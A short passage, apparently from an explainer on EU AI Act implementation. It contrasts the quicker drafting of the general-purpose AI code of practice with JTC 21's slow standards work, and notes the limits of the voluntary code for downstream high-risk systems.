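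The code of practice took about ten months to draft, while JTC 21 has been working on the Commission's request for more than three years. The independent experts who led the drafting could settle disagreements themselves instead of waiting for consensus among national delegations. But companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, and those that sign get no presumption of conformity. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The code also covers only the developer of the underlying model, so the provider of a ranking tool built on that model still has to show that the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
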